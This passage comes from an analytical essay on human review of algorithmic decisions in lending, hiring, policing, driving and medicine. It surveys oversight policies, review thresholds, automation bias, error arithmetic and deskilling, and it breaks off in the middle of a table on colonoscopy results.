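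SIFMA argued that sorting cases for human review in this way doesn't influence the decision, but that depends on what happens to the cases no person sees. A bank's filter may hold back a few suspicious payments and let the others through, which does the other customers no harm. But a hiring filter that sends the best 50 applications to the manager has rejected everyone else.

*Sampling* means that a person checks a random share of the cases, say one in thirty. Nobody has to know in advance which cases are risky, so sampling can reveal unexpected faults. However, it corrects only the mistakes in the sample. It suits recurring faults, because the firm can fix the cause and reopen similar cases, but it does little for somebody with an unusual problem.

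*Review on request* lets the people affected by a decision choose whether a human reviews it. The deployer doesn't have to predict which cases need review, because an applicant usually knows if her audio cut out or if the debt on her file belongs to her brother. But she has to know that software was involved and feel able to object. If the people with the most to lose are the least likely to ask, reviewers will spend their time on cases where less is at stake.

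Each of these designs can catch errors that the others miss. The lender could review all low-confidence refusals, a sample of the rest, and any other refusal if the applicant asks. The ten applicants whom the software wrongly refused with high confidence would then have some chance of a correction, though a smaller one than if a person checked every file.

### Who sets the threshold

The main objection is that whoever sets the threshold gains from sending fewer cases to people. Counting only its own costs, the lender profits from reviewing a group only if staff reverse more than about 2.7 percent of the refusals in it. If applicants' losses count too, review is worthwhile when staff reverse more than about 0.35 percent.

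The medium-confidence group, at 1 percent, lies between the two figures. A lender that can choose for itself will skip that group and save $15,000, and 30 applicants will lose a total of $60,000. The lender needn't be dishonest, because an analyst looking for the most efficient threshold will recommend this if they count only the lender's own costs. A manager with a backlog can also lower the required confidence from 95 to 90 percent in a settings file, which attracts much less attention than dismissing the reviewers.

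One reply is to make deployers publish their thresholds, so that regulators and applicants can compare them. The business associations don't agree on how much to reveal. SIFMA offered to state the criteria for a denial in exchange for the right to refuse review. AFSA opposed the August draft's requirement to tell refused applicants their score and any cut-off for automatic denial, because people could use the figures to game the system or copy the model.

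AFSA's point is a good reason to keep fraud filters secret. It is less convincing for a threshold that determines which refusals staff review, since an applicant who gamed it would gain only a review. A lender could also keep the threshold secret and still publish the share of refusals its staff reviewed and the share they reversed.

Another reply is to have an auditor check a sample of the cases that nobody reviewed and count the mistakes, but the sample has to come from where mistakes are most likely. If the lender reviews only the low-confidence group, 9,000 refusals go unreviewed, and 40 of them are mistakes that a reviewer would reverse. An auditor who draws 300 of the 9,000 at random has about a 25 percent chance of finding no mistakes. If all 300 come from the medium-confidence group, just beyond the lender's threshold, that chance falls to about 4 percent. Either way, the auditor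 must be able to recognise a mistake.

The most demanding reply is to let deployers reduce review only if they can prove the reduction is reasonable, as Colorado does when a company declines a second look because of cost. For a threshold, the natural proof would be a record of how many mistakes reviewers found at each level of confidence. To get that record, the lender would first have to review everything for a while, and do so again whenever the software or the mix of applicants changed much.

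A burden of proof like this is hardest on the small firms that most need the relaxation. A lender with 500 refusals a year would have about five correctable mistakes to learn from, far too few to show which group reviewers could safely skip. It could rely on figures the provider had collected from all its customers, but these would be good evidence only if the lender's applicants resembled those of the other customers.

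## The case against relying on individual reviewers

Some researchers doubt that reviewers reliably catch mistakes. They also think a review requirement can do harm, because it makes a bad system look safe enough to use and leaves the reviewer to take the blame when the system fails.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

The legal scholars and computer scientists who hold this view often start from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green examined 41 documents about how people should oversee algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American software that scores criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He found three kinds of requirement:

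- Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's federal directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision if the likely impact is high.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input, as a Washington State law on facial recognition does.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a token human, and it changes nothing in courts or child welfare offices, where a person already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials override the right outputs, and most of the studies Green reviewed suggest that they don't. None of the seven documents in the last group defines "meaningful". They mostly call for reviewers who are free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh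 all the relevant information, but Green found little evidence that this leads to better decisions.

Green also points out that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. That depends on the mistake, since a client adviser who can't predict who will find work may still notice that the file describes the wrong person.

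Green's other objection is that a review requirement gives legislators and the public a false sense of security. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Wisconsin's supreme court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but in 2016 it let judges use them in sentencing as long as the judges exercised their own discretion and saw a written list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

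Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless. This makes the court's position sound odder than it is, since judges consider plenty of evidence that influences a sentence without deciding it. But he is right that the judge's discretion did not make the scores more accurate.

A review requirement can also let an agency promote an algorithm while leaving staff responsible for its errors. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to check. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief himself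 said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the department's leaders chose to buy and use such a system.

Green thinks even perfect reviewers would be the wrong solution for some uses. If police in Detroit checked every match flawlessly, they would arrest fewer innocent people, but they could also defend the surveillance more easily. Better review does not address objections to the surveillance itself. This argument is weak against a program that scores job interviews, where most of the harm comes from wrong scores.

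### Testing the reviewers first

Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it, an approach he calls institutional oversight. He doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the algorithms run alone.

The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed accuracy and fairness tests strict enough for the stakes, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection.

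| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

An agency that wants staff to work with an algorithm has to test the two together. It could start with cheap online experiments on laypeople to find out where the collaboration goes wrong, then run laboratory tests with the people who would do the job. It may adopt the system only if these tests suggest that decisions improve and that staff can do the checking expected of them. After adoption, it would keep monitoring, for instance by comparing overrides across racial groups.

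The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. US federal agencies could publish their reports for comment, as they already do with draft regulations.

Under such a rule, the Polish job centres would have had to show in advance that advisers could spot a wrong category. The test would need to be realistic, because advisers in a laboratory don't face a queue or a manager who discourages overrides. Monitoring after launch should reveal some of these problems, but by then the agency has paid for the system and has a reason to keep it.

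The proposal also covers only governments. A private employer has no council to demand the evidence, so a regulator or a large customer would have to. And while an agency tests an algorithm, its staff keep making decisions without it. This matters little if they decide well, but the agency may have wanted the algorithm because they were deciding badly.

### Nine jobs for one person

It is hard to test reviewers without knowing what they are for, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers rarely say. The three American law professors disagree about how far to trust people or machines, and they take no collective position on which should decide. They criticize the habit of listing what humans do better than machines and then adding a human to supply it. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering shorthand for "men are better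 at, machines are better at". This is a trap because people and software affect each other, so the combination has faults that neither has alone.

They identify nine roles that a person in the loop may have. The hiring examples in the table are illustrations.

| Role | Purpose | In hiring, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adapt the result to an unusual case | Notice that a garbled transcript lowered a score |
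| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt the scoring when transcription breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain a rejection to the applicant |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Hear the applicant's side |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Sign the rejection |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Appear in the compliance file |
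| Friction | Slow the system down | Release rejections one at a time |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Keep a recruiter employed |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Help an applicant use the video tool |

A Michigan system for detecting benefit fraud shows how necessary the corrective role can be. The software flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. An audit later found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but this suggests that review prevented many false accusations. It also supports Green's argument, because a process whose fraud findings are wrong 44 percent of the time even with human review should never have been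 in use.

One person often has several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. Crootof and colleagues stress that not all of them are meant to make decisions more accurate, and that a legislator may even accept less accuracy to serve another value. Friction is the clearest example, because a recruiter who is there to slow the process down has to work slowly, which makes it harder to get through the files and correct mistakes.

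Holding reviewers accountable can also discourage them from correcting errors. Suppose a hiring manager must justify every override of a software score in writing but can follow the score without comment. If the manager hires someone despite a low score and the hire turns out badly, everyone knows whose decision it was. The manager will probably follow the score more often, including when it is wrong. A manager who must explain scores without knowing how the software produced them may also invent plausible reasons. An applicant who finds those reasons convincing won't complain, so a mistake in the score stays hidden.

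The roles also need different measures of success. A reviewer who hears out 300 applicants and changes no decisions may have done a dignitary job perfectly, but if 30 of the rejections were wrong, the reviewer has failed at the corrective job by leaving all 30 uncorrected.

Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state the human reviewer's role and then regulate the whole arrangement, including the software's design, the staff's working conditions and the organisation around them. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples.

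### The moral crumple zone

Taking the blame is one of the nine roles, and a reviewer can end up in it without anyone planning it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this phenomenon after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed or bought it.

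Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account went no further than their mistakes.

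Not every failure of automation produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly in a certain order. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most exposed to blame right after a dramatic accident, before anyone has examined the design.

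### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had the job of monitoring the car's systems and taking over in an emergency, which meant sitting and watching for most of a shift.

Video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down just before the impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

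The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, published preliminary findings two months later. As Elish recounts, the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

In its final report of November 2019, the board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least brake. But the board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails. Months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.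 It could check recordings of its drivers but seldom did. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

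Tempe only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could see the road and had a working brake, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and the board did hold her mainly responsible. But Uber made one person's attention the last protection against software that couldn't handle an ordinary pedestrian. It was predictable that a driver would eventually have a lapse, yet only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

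### The reply: four conditions for effective oversight

Researchers who think oversight can work accept most of these criticisms, and take them as a guide to what a reviewer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They give names to the four conditions that the Polish job centres only partly met:

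- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores.
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. The person needn't know everything.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can remove it.
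- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. Someone who wants the system to discriminate fails this condition, as does someone who can't be bothered to stop it.

All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the task. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three for moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Elish's "moral crumple zone" can then be defined more precisely as a person who is blamed without meeting the conditions for responsibility.

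People's feelings about their role also seem to depend on whether they have a meaningful choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

Vasquez had causal power because she could brake and steer. She had epistemic access as long as she watched the road, but the car gave her no useful warning that its software was having trouble identifying something ahead.

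Self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues illustrate it with the overseer of a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. If she looks at her phone, that goes beyond a wandering mind and may mean that her intentions no longer suit the role. The researchers say that "learned carelessness", in which people gradually stop checking a reliable system because nothing bad happens, could count as a failure of either self-control or intentions.

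Vasquez was not fully responsible if the job made sustained attention impossible, because she then lacked self-control. If she could have watched the road and chose not to, she was responsible, though no more effective. The difference matters much less for Uber, because either failure was foreseeable. The account also allows several people to share responsibility. Uber's managers could have kept the second crew member or checked the recordings, and they arguably met the first three conditions more clearly than Vasquez did.

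Of these conditions, the AI Act covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but contains little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14's list requires reviewers to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. The garbled transcript in the video interviews is an input, so a hiring manager could understand the score perfectly and still miss the fault.

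### Spreading oversight across an organisation

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions sees only part of a system. In 2025, researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work out how the parts of oversight should fit together. Gaube and colleagues published the resulting framework.

The framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. *Real-time* oversight covers individual outputs, *systemic* oversight covers patterns over many cases, and *compliance* oversight covers legal and contractual duties. These layers roughly match the hiring manager, the technician and the compliance officer in the hiring example. People in each layer go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass a problem they can't solve to another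 layer.

In Tempe, the driver was the real-time layer. In a working systemic layer, engineers would have looked for pedestrians the software had misidentified on earlier trips, and supervisors would have reviewed the recordings for drivers whose attention was slipping. A compliance layer could have kept cars off the road until someone had dealt with both problems. Uber's systemic and compliance layers were weak, so it relied almost entirely on the driver.

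The researchers also wrote a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template helps people think, but the researchers didn't measure whether it prevents harm. They concede that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and turn reviewers into scapegoats, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents.

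Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which four groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. They also wanted a clear idea of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI decided, colleagues to consult and a sense that their work contributed something. The study covered how the work felt to participants, so it can't show which approach catches the most mistakes.

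### Duties on the organisation

Critics and supporters of non-waivable review agree that an organisation hasn't done its duty just by appointing a reviewer. EPIC and its allies want Colorado to disregard rubber-stamp reviews, and the Platform Work Directive requires companies to provide enough staff and protect staff who override automated decisions. Green would hold agency leaders accountable for adopting a system. Reviewers could still be blamed, but less so if the agency should never have used the system or couldn't reasonably expect anyone to oversee it.

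*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar view from computer science. It classifies the ways these arrangements fail, finds that many failures are outside the person's control, and urges legislators to assign responsibility accordingly instead of scapegoating the human.

The two sides still disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether the reviewers are effective. Supporters of a fixed rule would keep the reviewers because they think some protection is better than none. Green would keep the system out of use until the reviewers had been tested. A rule that required only a human at the wheel would have allowed Uber's car out that evening. A rule like Green's, applied to companies, would have required Uber to show first that one person alone in a car at night could stay alert for a whole shift.

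## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A test like the one Green proposes needs a pass mark, and it has to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn as well as the mistakes they catch.

### The arithmetic of review

Whether review lowers the number of errors depends on three rates. The error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that reviewers overrule. Per decision, review removes *h* × *e* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*), so it lowers the total only if

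*h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If software gets 2 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong, it makes 200 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of those mistakes but wrongly override 5 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions would fix 120 errors and introduce 490, raising the total from 200 to 570. At the same catch rate, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers override less than about 1.2 percent of the correct decisions (120 out of 9,800).

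The software alone is right 98 percent of the time. When these reviewers check its decisions, the final decision is right only 94 percent of the time, though that is still high enough that they are not obviously bad at their job.

The same condition can be written as *h* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*. With 2 percent errors, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, but the reviewers in the example are only 12 times as likely. In other words, review lowers the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 120 of the 610 overrides are right, or about one in five. A manager can estimate this share without knowing any of the three rates by having someone carefully re-examine a sample of overrides.

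The formula assumes that a justified override produces the right answer. That holds for yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, and then review does worse than the formula predicts.

The table shows how quickly this limit falls as the software improves. It assumes 10,000 decisions and reviewers who catch 60 percent of the mistakes and override 1 percent of the correct decisions. The last column gives the false-override rate at which review stops helping.

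| Outputs that are wrong | Errors without review | Errors with review | Break-even false-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 490 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 295 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 200 | 178 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 139 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 120 | 0.3% |

The same people who halve the errors of a poor system more than double those of a good one.

The limit also changes if some errors do more harm than others. In the first example, review is still worthwhile if a missed mistake does more than about four times as much harm as a false override (490 divided by 120). That could easily be true for an employer whose reviewers check only rejections, because a false override leads only to an unnecessary interview. For a bank that blocks suspicious payments, a false override may do more harm than a missed mistake, because it lets a thief keep the money.

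A count of errors also doesn't show who is harmed by them. If 200 wrong rejections all fall on applicants who learned English as adults, rather than at random, the employer may be discriminating unlawfully. And a catch rate of 60 percent isn't reassuring if reviewers find every wrong postcode but miss every garbled transcript.

### Why rare mistakes are harder to spot

The table keeps the catch rate at 60 percent in every row, which probably overstates how well reviewers do, because people find a smaller share of the things they look for when those things are rare.

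Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as an airport screener searches bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Some of these misses were hasty keystrokes. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, although it persisted in later experiments with harder images.

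Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 12 percent of cancers in a set of mammograms where half the images showed cancer. When the researchers slipped the same images into the regular workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30 percent.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up the search sooner and need stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. That also reduces false alarms, so it isn't irrational. Reviewers can miss fewer mistakes by acting on weaker evidence, but they will then usually override more correct outputs. Only better information or more skill reliably reduces both kinds of error.

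Reviewers also have less chance to learn from mistakes when mistakes are rare. A reviewer who checks 50 decisions a day encounters about one mistake a day if the software gets 2 percent wrong, but only about one a month if it gets 0.1 percent wrong. At that rate, reviewers may not learn what a mistake looks like unless somebody points out the ones they missed.

### Professionals who followed fair and biased advice alike

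The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers on an error that was hard to overlook. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay.

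The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their earnings depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had the fair software and 477 had the generic version. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the software graded each characteristic, for example with two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman.

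The professionals gave as much weight to the generic software's advice as to the fair version's. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair software this preference disappeared, and with the generic software it became a preference for men. The generic software also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

The professionals didn't follow either version of the software closely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, and the groups with software earned no more than the group without it. So the professionals let a bias through while ignoring much good advice, which means a low *h* and a high *f* in the formula.

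EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but the experiment may be better evidence about reviewers' motives than about their ability to notice discrimination. The professionals' pay depended on picking good performers, and the generic software predicted performance better in the researchers' checks, at about 91 percent accuracy against 85. Refusing to discriminate could therefore cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. Sterz and colleagues would probably say that they lacked fitting intentions. The task was also outside their expertise, since a bank officer has no special skill at guessing how many sums a stranger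 can do.

### A bias that nobody can see in one vacancy

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Washington and Indiana University that was closer to ordinary recruitment, though it used online volunteers instead of professionals. Participants received a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally well qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him because they took it as a sign of inattention.

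Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had set to be neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. After exclusions, 528 people and 1,526 choices remained.

Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants picked White and non-White candidates about equally often. The table shows the estimated probability that two of the three people they picked for well-paid jobs were White.

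| Recommendations | Probability of a White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
| Recommend only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% |
| Recommend only non-White candidates | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the software's. They resisted slightly when the bias was extreme. In some conditions, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices substantially towards them. Hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis.

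The most likely reason these volunteers followed the software so closely, when the European professionals mostly didn't, is that the Washington candidates were equally good. If two CVs are equally strong, taking the software's recommendation saves time without leading to a worse choice. In the European study, the applicants differed in income, education and other things that the professionals had opinions about.

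This also means that no single choice in the Washington study was a mistake. If software breaks three ties out of four in favour of the White candidate, a manager who has filled four vacancies with its help can't tell that anything is wrong. Fair software would favour White candidates in at least three of four ties about 31 percent of the time. Over a hundred vacancies, though, fair software would almost never produce a 75 to 25 split. So somebody with access to the totals, such as the technician in the hiring example by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, has to look for this fault.

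Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such traces of bias. But the experiment shows only that participants didn't do so when nobody had asked them to look for discrimination. They thought the study was about efficiency and how closely AI agreed with people. A recruiter asked to look for discrimination might do somewhat better, at least when the bias is extreme.

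### When the software is better than its reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, which is what reviewers do.

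How well people and AI did together depended most on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on classifying photographs of birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. People seem to have known when to trust themselves on the birds, but they overruled the AI too often on the reviews.

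The meta-analysis covered studies up to mid-2023, and since then AI has increasingly outperformed the people using it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and access to GPT-4 made little difference to their diagnostic reasoning scores. Doctors who could use it scored 76 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access to it.

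Two studies in *Science* in 2026 widened the gap. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on tasks that included real emergency cases, at several points between a patient's arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

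In October, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist doctors with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system was right 80.3 percent of the time and the doctors 46.8 percent. Much of this ability doesn't depend on Microsoft's system, since GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9 percent of the difficult cases right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

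The doctors in this study worked separately from the machine and did not review its answers, so the study measured neither a catch rate nor a false-override rate. But the scores give an idea of how hard review would be. The system got about 253 of the 304 difficult cases right and 51 wrong. If a doctor could correct 36 percent of the wrong answers, that would fix about 18. This is probably generous, since cases the machine gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too. To avoid doing harm overall, the doctor could then spoil no more than about 18 of the 253 correct diagnoses. Working without help, a doctor who scored 36 percent on those 253 cases would get about 162 wrong. The doctor would therefore have to accept the machine's answer over their own in about nine out of ten of those 162 cases.

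Doctors may still be able to catch mistakes in diagnoses they would not have found themselves, because checking a diagnosis can be much easier than finding it. Once somebody suggests a rare disease, a doctor can look up the criteria and order the test. How often doctors would do this correctly is an open question.

The comparison also put doctors at a disadvantage in some ways. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, as UA.News points out, and Microsoft didn't include them. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the consultations were simulated in writing, and that the system could generate a finding if the patient's file didn't contain one. When clinicians checked 71 records from the collection behind the emergency cases, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the other records contain mistakes at a similar rate, some of the doctors' and the machine's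 answers were wrongly marked as errors. A hospital that measures its own reviewers against old records will have the same problem.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still be useful if they have information the system lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. A hiring manager who listens to the recording can hear that the microphone failed, even if the software is better at predicting who will do the job well. A manager who reads only the garbled transcript has the same information as the software and is worse at using it, so they will probably add more mistakes than they remove. This is a good argument for giving reviewers the original evidence and telling them which kinds of mistake to look for.

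It also suggests that the doctor could do a narrower job, checking whether the system had the right facts about the patient rather than deciding whether to agree with its diagnosis. Other roles on Crootof and colleagues' list, such as hearing the applicant's side, don't require the person to be more accurate than the machine.

### Reviewing what a language model writes

In most of these experiments, the software produced a score or a recommendation. Language models also write out their reasoning, which gives a reviewer more to check and more to be persuaded by.

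In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in ChatGPT's advice. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They saw ChatGPT's advice on six written cases and were free to ignore it. Half of them received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. The first group scored about 85 percent on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 percent. The training didn't stop the mistakes from lowering scores. It may have reduced their effect, but the study had no untrained group to compare with.

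How people have used the AI before also seems to affect whether they catch its mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people who got direct answers came to rely on the AI more over time than people who got help thinking for themselves. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors.

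Spatola's article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. If the effect holds in offices, reviewers lose the habit of checking during the same months that the system works well and they get faster. A deployer who tests reviewers in the first week would then overestimate how well they will do in the sixth month.

### Do people lose the skill they need for review?

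A reviewer must be able to judge the work, and most people learned to judge it by doing it. If software does the work instead, their ability to judge it may fade.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced such a tool and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

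Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to "before" and "after". The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both, and the association remained. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the groups may still differ in other ways. The study also doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect the result a good deal. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more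 dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

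| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
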